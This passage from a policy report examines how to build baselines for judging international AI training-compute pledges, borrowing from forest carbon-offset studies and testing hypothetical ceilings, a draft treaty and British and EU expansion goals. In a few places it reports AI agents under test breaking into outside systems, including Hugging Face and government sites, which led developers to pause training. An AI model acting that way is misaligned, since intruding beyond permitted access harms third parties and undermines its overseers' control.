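The 6.1 percent figure may be somewhat too low. West and colleagues counted a project's reduction as zero if it was not statistically significant, which left small but real reductions out of the total. They also cite a study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that used a larger sample and found significant average effects, with deforestation of 0.2 percent a year at project sites and 0.4 percent in matched areas. Even reductions of that size were far smaller than the developers had claimed.

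Verra, which certified the projects, questioned the method but accepted that there was room for improvement, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Later work has supported the main finding. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that contributed to the study, reports that only a minority achieved meaningful reductions.

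West and colleagues suggest three reasons why the developers' baselines were too high. Developers may have misjudged future deforestation by relying on alarming past trends. Baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, even if the causes of deforestation changed. And some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. The study can't separate these explanations, but the first two don't involve bad faith, so an honest AI baseline extrapolated from past growth could also be too high.

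### Finding a comparison group for an AI pledge

Synthetic controls would be attractive for AI because they don't require predicting compute growth. If the whole industry slowed down, the comparison countries would slow down too, and a country that had pledged restraint would get no credit for the general slowdown.

The synthetic control method would not work for the United States. A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison countries, with no negative weights, so it can never be higher than the highest of them. The United States has about three quarters of the capacity of the world's leading AI supercomputers, far more than any other country. An analyst could match growth rates instead of levels, but this assumes that the leader and the followers would have grown in parallel without the pledge. That looks doubtful, because China's training compute has grown more slowly than the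 rest of the world's since 2021.

A weighted average of the United States and smaller countries could match China's level of computing capacity. The United States has about five times China's capacity, so it would need only about a fifth of the weight, but it would still supply most of the computing power in the average (own calculation). It also can't serve as an untreated comparison, because it restricts China's access to chips, its developers respond to Chinese competition, and it would probably be a party to any agreement that China signed.

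Comparisons are more promising for middle-sized countries, especially for pledges about installed capacity. Britain could be compared with an average of countries such as France, Germany and Japan. But one large data centre can multiply a country's capacity within a year or two, as Stargate UAE is projected to do. A single project in one comparison country could therefore distort the average, a risk that a forest study can reduce by averaging over many areas.

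Having few countries also limits the placebo tests. Suppose the gap between a country and its synthetic control is larger than in any of $J$ placebo tests on other countries. If the pledge had no effect and every country were equally likely to show the largest gap, this would still happen by chance with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{J+1}$$

With nine comparison countries, the lowest possible $p$-value is 10 percent. Reaching the conventional 5 percent threshold requires 19 comparison countries (own calculation), but fewer than 19 have a useful series of large training runs. By contrast, West and colleagues could start with 1,000 comparison areas for each project.

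Satellite data also covered deforestation in every area and year from 2001 to 2020, whether or not anyone there wanted to report it. The corresponding data for AI depend heavily on disclosure, and most models in Epoch AI's database have no training-compute figure.

A comparison country must also be unaffected by the pledge. If developers respond to a national ceiling by moving training runs abroad, compute falls in the pledging country and rises in the comparison countries, which makes the pledge appear to reduce compute by more than it does. West and colleagues mention a similar danger for forests, where someone could deliberately degrade the control areas to make a project look more effective.

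Another of their tests may be easier to adapt. They compared sites where projects were already running with sites where projects would start later. If countries joined an AI agreement in different years, analysts could compare early members with countries that had not yet joined but later did. These two groups are probably more alike than members and countries that never join. The comparison would still understate the pledge's effect if future members began to adjust during negotiations, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

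### Who should set the baseline, and when

West and colleagues recommend that government agencies set baselines instead of project developers. Agencies have less to gain from selling credits and can account for public policies that affect a whole region. In November 2023, Verra announced that it would manage the process itself, without requiring any link to a government programme. This removes developers' direct control, but Verra, as a certifier, also has an interest in a busy market for credits.

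A government making a national AI pledge is in the developer's position. The equivalent reform would give the task to a body outside that government, such as a technical secretariat serving all the parties. This body should probably commission several independent teams, as India did, and publish the range of their results. A single official number would hide the uncertainty, and governments may distrust an estimate from an organisation based in a rival country.

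An outside body would still depend on governments and companies for confidential data. If the baseline starts from a country's largest current training run and the government overstates that run by a factor of three, the baseline at the target date will also be three times too high, given the same growth rate. The body would therefore need to review the data as well as the model. South Africa's climate baseline is a partial precedent. A modelling company checked the structure of its energy model and some of the results, and a team convened by the World Bank reviewed the wider process.

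The best time to fix a baseline is less obvious. The case for fixing it before the negotiations still stands, but forest baselines fixed for ten years became outdated, and compute baselines would become outdated faster. The difference between growth of 4x and 5x a year compounds to a factor of nine over ten years (own calculation), whereas the competing estimates of China's carbon intensity in 2020 differed by a factor of only 1.4 after 15 years.

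For forests, West and colleagues propose a dynamic baseline, which is updated with new data from the comparison areas. Countries making an AI agreement could fix the baseline's formula and data sources before negotiations begin, then recalculate the baseline at each review. The new data should measure things the pledging country can't easily influence, such as world chip production or training compute in countries outside the agreement.

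A dynamic baseline tied to worldwide growth works better for small countries than for large ones. If the United States restrained its developers, worldwide growth would slow and the baseline would fall with it, which would understate what the pledge had achieved. For the United States, and perhaps for China, it would be safer to keep the original forecast and revise it only for specific outside events, such as a disruption of Taiwan's chip factories. Among the ten countries in the Danish Energy Agency's review, only Mexico had a law that required regular revisions and named the circumstances that could trigger an earlier one. The parties to an AI agreement would need to settle a similar list before signing, because each will later have a reason to argue that some event should count.

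## Government AI pledges measured against the baseline

A search of news and official texts up to December 2026 found no state that had pledged to limit its training compute. Governments signed or announced several AI agreements in autumn 2026, after AI agents being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems, but none of these agreements contains a figure in FLOP.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories called for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They didn't name any thresholds, and The Straits Times'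 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement doesn't outright suggest a slowdown.

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to official texts from both sides quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

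Nine companies and nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The developers among them committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Such mechanisms make a pause possible, but the declaration doesn't specify when anyone has to use them.

The ceilings tested below are therefore either hypothetical or taken from a proposal. The expansion pledges are real.

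### A hypothetical Chinese ceiling

Suppose China pledges to keep every training run below $10^{28}$ FLOP until the end of August 2028. The baseline could start from GLM-4-Plus, which the Chinese company now called Z.ai released in August 2024 and trained with an estimated $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The table projects this figure four years forward at growth rates from Epoch AI's study of Chinese and other models (own calculation).

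| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Baseline for August 2028 | Depth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9x | China, preferred fit | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ | −0.6 |
| 3.1x | China, single largest model at each time | $3.3 \times 10^{27}$ | −0.5 |
| 3.5x | China, lowest BIC | $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ | −0.3 |
| 4.2x | Elsewhere, single largest model at each time | $1.1 \times 10^{28}$ | 0.05 |
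| 4.8x | Elsewhere, preferred fit | $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ | 0.3 |

The pledge would not constrain training compute at any of the Chinese growth rates. It would at the rates for other countries, but only barely at 4.2x a year. The Chinese rates are the better baseline if the conditions behind them, including the shortage of good chips, would continue without the pledge. An analyst who prefers 4.8x needs a reason to expect China to stop falling behind.

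These are central estimates with a wide prediction band. The next table gives the probability that the ceiling binds, using the two scatter values from the earlier forecasts. It assumes a slope error of 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, which is the difference between the 2.9x and 3.5x fits (own calculation).

| Growth per year | Scatter 0.35 | Scatter 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9x | 11% | 22% |
| 3.5x | 29% | 36% |
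| 4.8x | 72% | 64% |

With cut-offs of 10 and 90 percent, every cell is undetermined, even at the growth rate where the ceiling looked most clearly empty. A negotiator who saw only the central estimates would be far too confident.

### Starting from one model or from the fitted line

All of these figures depend on GLM-4-Plus. If $C_0$ is the compute of the starting model, $b$ the slope and $h$ the number of years to the target date $T$, the forecast is

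$$\log_{10} \hat{C}(T) = \log_{10} C_0 + b\,h = (a + b\,T) + \varepsilon_0$$

Here $a + bT$ is the fitted line at the target date and $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting model's distance above the line. That distance carries over in full to the forecast for any target date, and so does any error in the estimate for GLM-4-Plus.

Even if the starting model isn't known to be unusual, it can be off the trend line, just as the last model can, so the variance from scatter doubles from $\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2$. With growth of 2.9x a year and a scatter of 0.35, this raises the probability that the ceiling binds from 11 to 16 percent (own calculation).

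GLM-4-Plus looks unusually large. DeepSeek-R1, released five months later, used about a ninth of its estimated compute, and Qwen3-Max, released a year after GLM-4-Plus, used less than half. The table shows how the baseline changes if an analyst starts from either of the later models instead (own calculation).

| Starting model | 2.9x a year | 3.5x a year | 4.8x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus, August 2024 | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
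| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $1 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $6 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ |

If the baseline starts from either of the later models, the ceiling does not constrain compute at any of the three growth rates. At 4.8x a year, switching the starting point between GLM-4-Plus and Qwen3-Max changes the baseline by a factor of about 13, more than switching the growth rate between 2.9x and 4.8x does.

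Starting from a record-holder is still defensible, since the pledge limits the largest run, not a typical one. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the fitted line and add the average amount by which earlier Chinese records exceeded it. There may also be larger Chinese models from 2026 with no published compute estimate, which would make Qwen3-Max too low a starting point.

The chip supply offers a check that doesn't depend on any starting model. A run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would need about 1.1 million H100s running for nine months at 40 percent utilisation (own calculation). ChinaTalk estimated that all the compute available to China in early 2026, including smuggled and rented chips, was equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. China could probably assemble enough chips for such a run by 2028, but a very large share of them would have to go to one developer. Overall, the evidence suggests that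 the pledge is probably empty, though an analyst who expected China to catch up quickly could reasonably disagree.

For the United States, the same ceiling would have a depth of 0.6 to 0.9, because growth of four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at between $4 \times 10^{28}$ and $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP by August 2028 (own calculation). If the trend held, a treaty with the same limit for both countries would mainly restrain the United States.

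### Limits on growth, limits relative to something else, and triggers

A government could promise to limit how fast its largest run grows instead of how large it gets. If the pledge allows growth of $g_p$ a year and the baseline grows at $g_b$, the depth after $h$ years is

$$D = h \log_{10} \frac{g_b}{g_p}$$

If the pledge and the baseline start from the same training run, the starting level cancels out, so the dispute over GLM-4-Plus would no longer affect the depth. But the depth becomes very sensitive to the baseline's growth rate. A hypothetical Chinese limit of 3x a year, kept for four years, has a depth of −0.06 against a baseline of 2.9x a year, 0.3 against 3.5x and 0.8 against 4.8x (own calculation).

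The starting level still affects what the country can build. A government that expects a limit on growth in training compute has a reason to encourage one very large run first, because every later allowance is a multiple of it. The size of the largest run also grows in jumps, so a yearly limit could forbid a jump that a limit on the four-year average would allow.

A government could also tie its limit to economic output, as China's carbon-intensity target does for emissions. For compute, such a limit would be nearly as strict as a freeze. Suppose China promised that its largest training run would grow no faster than its economy, and the economy grew 5 percent a year. The limit would rise 22 percent in four years, while a baseline growing 2.9x a year would rise 71-fold, giving the pledge a depth of 1.8 (own calculation).

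Optimistic growth forecasts are a major problem in climate baselines but would do almost no harm here. Assuming economic growth of 8 percent a year instead of 4 would raise the limit by only 0.08 orders of magnitude over five years (own calculation).

A limit relative to compute elsewhere is useful because a worldwide slowdown doesn't count as national restraint. Suppose China pledged to keep its leading models below a tenth of the compute of leading models in other countries. Without any pledge, Chinese models would use about a fiftieth as much compute as those models by August 2028 on Epoch AI's preferred trends, and about a fourteenth on the lowest-BIC trends (own calculation), so the pledge would require no change in either case. But if American developers stopped training large models, China could break the limit without changing its own plans. For the United States, a limit relative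 to the world's largest training run would be circular, since an American company usually conducts that run.

Thresholds can also trigger duties instead of setting limits. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and gives its developer extra obligations. The formula for model counts in the section on forecasts gives an estimate of how many models such a duty would cover. If a country's largest run of the year is $10^{26}$ FLOP and uses 16 percent of the country's training compute, about 14 models exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the largest run uses half of the compute, which is more likely in a country with few developers, only about five do (own calculation).

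Comparing a pledge with the compute baseline shows how many models a duty covers, but not how much it changes what developers do. A developer that would have tested its models anyway only has some extra paperwork. The compute record might still contain indirect evidence of changed behavior. If an unusual number of models appeared just below $10^{25}$ FLOP after the duty took effect, developers were probably changing their plans to avoid it.

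### A treaty proposal with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would set much lower limits, banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP that further train an existing model. Developers would have to report runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP in advance, including all code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve them.

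The version published in July 2026 still acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes its thresholds as best guesses that need further study. The cap is still a good test case because the draft defines what counts toward it. The draft uses the higher of two totals, one with operations converted to a standard 16-bit format and one in whatever format the developer used. Each party must also stop any entity in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits. That wording could make two governments responsible for the same run, which is harmless for a cap.

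The table compares the cap with past large training runs, without allowing for growth (own calculation). The figure for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, is based on its 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens.

| Country | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Depth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.7 |
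| Britain, if the laboratory's headquarters count | Gemini Ultra | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.7 |
| China | GLM-4-Plus | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.6 |

The result for the United States and China holds for any growth rate or starting model. Even if their largest runs stopped growing, both countries would have to give up runs of a size they had already carried out. If Google DeepMind counts as American, Gemini Ultra no longer supports the British result. The Emirati result assumes that someone there would train another model as large as Falcon 180B.

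It is less certain whether the cap binds South Korea and Israel. In Epoch AI's list, training HyperCLOVA, from South Korea's NAVER, took $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in September 2021, and training Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from Israel's AI21 Labs, took $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ a month earlier. Both were below the cap, but growth of about 1.4x a year in South Korea and 1.2x in Israel would have been enough to reach it by the end of 2026 (own calculation). All the published trends are much faster than this, so the cap probably binds both countries, unless their developers have stopped training large models of their own.

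Most countries have never trained a model of this size and have no known plans to. The cap doesn't restrict them now, but the lower threshold for approval could still affect their researchers. In 2021 the Technical University of Munich and several partners used $3.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train a model of protein sequences. A year later, Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Runway developed with another Munich university, took $5.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Under the draft, both projects would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

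The draft's other restrictions may matter more to such countries. It would prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities and restrict research into better training methods. The drafters included the research restrictions because efficiency gains would otherwise let models under the cap keep improving. A calculation based only on the cap therefore understates what the agreement would require.

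At the other end of the proposed range, a common ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would begin to bind different countries at different times. A run of size $C_0$ that grows by a factor of $g$ a year reaches a ceiling $C$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/C_0)}{\ln g}$$

years. From Grok 4, the worldwide trend would have reached $10^{27}$ FLOP by the beginning of 2026. Chinese growth of 2.9x to 3.5x would reach it in 2027 if the analyst starts from GLM-4-Plus, but only in 2029 from Qwen3-Max (own calculation). Until then, China could honour the ceiling without giving anything up.

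### Britain's and the EU's expansion pledges

In January 2025, the British government accepted a recommendation in its AI Opportunities Action Plan to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. This requires growth of about 1.8x a year over five years, or about 1.65x a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, almost six years later (own calculation).

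The table compares the five-year version with several possible baselines (own calculation).

| Baseline | Growth over five years | Depth of the British pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | None | 1.3 |
| Leading public AI supercomputers, 1.9x a year | 25-fold | −0.1 |
| All leading AI supercomputers, 2.5x a year | 98-fold | −0.7 |
| Frontier training compute, 4x to 5x a year | 1,000-fold to 3,100-fold | −1.7 to −2.2 |

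The British pledge looks very weak against frontier training compute, partly because training compute also grows through longer runs, which require no additional capacity. In Epoch AI's breakdown, growth in the number and speed of chips alone comes to 2.4x a year (own calculation), almost the same as the growth rate of leading supercomputers. Training compute is therefore an unfairly high baseline for a capacity pledge.

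The buyer's sector affects the baseline because public and private buyers fund chip purchases differently. A company can borrow against expected revenue, while a research ministry has to compete with other departments for its budget. A trend based on private data centres would therefore overstate what a public body would probably have bought.

The baseline also depends on the country, and Britain's is hard to judge. In August 2024, a newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the same research resource. That makes it doubtful that Britain would have followed the worldwide public-sector trend without a new commitment. If it would have invested little for several years, the pledge has a depth close to 1.3. If the government had only postponed the spending while it reviewed its plans, the depth may be near zero.

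British budget documents would be more useful for settling this question than another worldwide dataset. Even the comparison with the trend for leading public systems is only approximate, because that trend covers the largest single machines, while the British pledge concerns the total capacity of a national resource.

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which implies growth of at least 1.17x to 1.25x a year (own calculation). Leading AI supercomputers are growing much faster, at 2.5x a year, but the EU's goal covers data centres of every kind, including those that host websites and company records, and these have no reason to grow as fast as AI.

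The appropriate baseline is the earlier growth of data-centre capacity in the EU. The table, calculated for this report using hypothetical growth rates, shows how the assessment would depend on that rate.

| Growth without the pledge | Depth with a five-year deadline | Depth with a seven-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 15% a year | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 20% a year | 0.1 | −0.1 |

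At 20 percent a year, whether the pledge is empty depends on which deadline the Commission chooses. The range of two years lets the Commission claim success in a case where the EU did nothing unusual, though it may look like sensible caution.

Operators usually state data-centre capacity in megawatts, but newer chips perform more operations per unit of electricity. If the EU triples its capacity in megawatts, its computing power will therefore more than triple. An analyst should compare a pledge in megawatts with a baseline in megawatts, and should not credit the pledge with gains from better chips.

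Private companies will also build most of the new capacity, so it is hard to credit the Commission with the result. Faster permits might persuade a company to build a data centre in the EU that it would otherwise have built elsewhere, or might only help it finish a planned one sooner. Either would raise the capacity figures for the target year, but only the first would be a lasting addition.

### Pledges with no compute quantity

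On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* describes the accord as under 400 words long, with four substantive points. The accord calls for internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, measures to keep AI systems from unintentionally hacking others, and oversight by internal teams and an independent external auditor.

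None of this involves an amount of compute, so $C$ and $E$ in the depth formulas cannot be assigned values, and the compute baseline does not apply. A company could comply equally well whether it increased its largest run tenfold or stopped training altogether.

That doesn't make the accord shallow. An analyst could still measure its depth against a different kind of conduct, such as how many companies already employed an external auditor and what access the auditor had, but the accord's wording makes even this difficult. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies on foreign investment points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly. A company that adopted none of the controls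 would arguably not have broken any promise.

The Paris declaration has a similar weakness. It commits developers to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That phrase ties the requirement to what the companies already do, so this part of the declaration requires almost no change from them. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, which is easier to test because anyone can count such reports published before and after November 2026.

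Some pledges without a FLOP figure could affect compute indirectly. If governments required independent evaluation before every deployment, as the September call proposes, developers might release fewer models and train fewer large ones. A compute trend could show this slowdown, but it would only be a side effect of the pledge and could have many other causes.

### A shortfall with other causes

Suppose the United States had pledged in July 2025 to slow the growth of its largest training runs. On the worldwide trend, the largest run would have reached about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by September 2026, but the largest run with a published estimate was still Grok 4, at $5 \times 10^{26}$. This apparent shortfall of 0.8 orders of magnitude would have made the pledge look very successful.

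No such pledge existed, so the shortfall must have had other causes. Companies may have disclosed less about their runs, moved compute from pretraining to other uses, or lacked chips. The same factors would be alternative explanations for any shortfall attributed to a real pledge from that period.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*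 (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The companies attributed these pauses to safety and security problems in their own systems, not to a government pledge on training compute. But if the US government had signed a compute ceiling in the summer of 2026, any reduction in compute from the pauses would have looked like an effect of the ceiling in a simple comparison with the trend.

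If a pause delays the largest run by $d$ years and growth would otherwise have been 5x a year, compute falls short of the trend by $d \log_{10} 5$ orders of magnitude. The shortfall would be about 0.03 for a two-week delay, 0.17 for three months and 0.7 for a year (own calculation). The two-week figure is too small to detect, given errors of a factor of two or three in the compute estimates. The August pauses alone therefore couldn't explain a large shortfall, but an open-ended pause at a leading developer could.

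The August pauses also affected reinforcement learning, so they may not show up in outsiders' compute estimates at all.

To separate a pledge's effect from other causes of a slowdown, an analyst needs evidence about developers' decisions as well as compute totals. A cancelled chip order or a smaller planned training run would suggest that the pledge had an effect if internal documents showed that the developer made the change because of the ceiling. It would also help to know whether developers in countries outside the agreement slowed down at the same time, although both groups might have been reacting to the same incidents.

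Sometimes the causes of a dip in training compute can't be separated. A company might pause after an accident partly because it expects a government to impose a limit, in which case the expected pledge explains some of the dip. But a government might also promise a limit because its companies have already paused, and then the pledge explains very little of it. The compute record would look the same in both cases.
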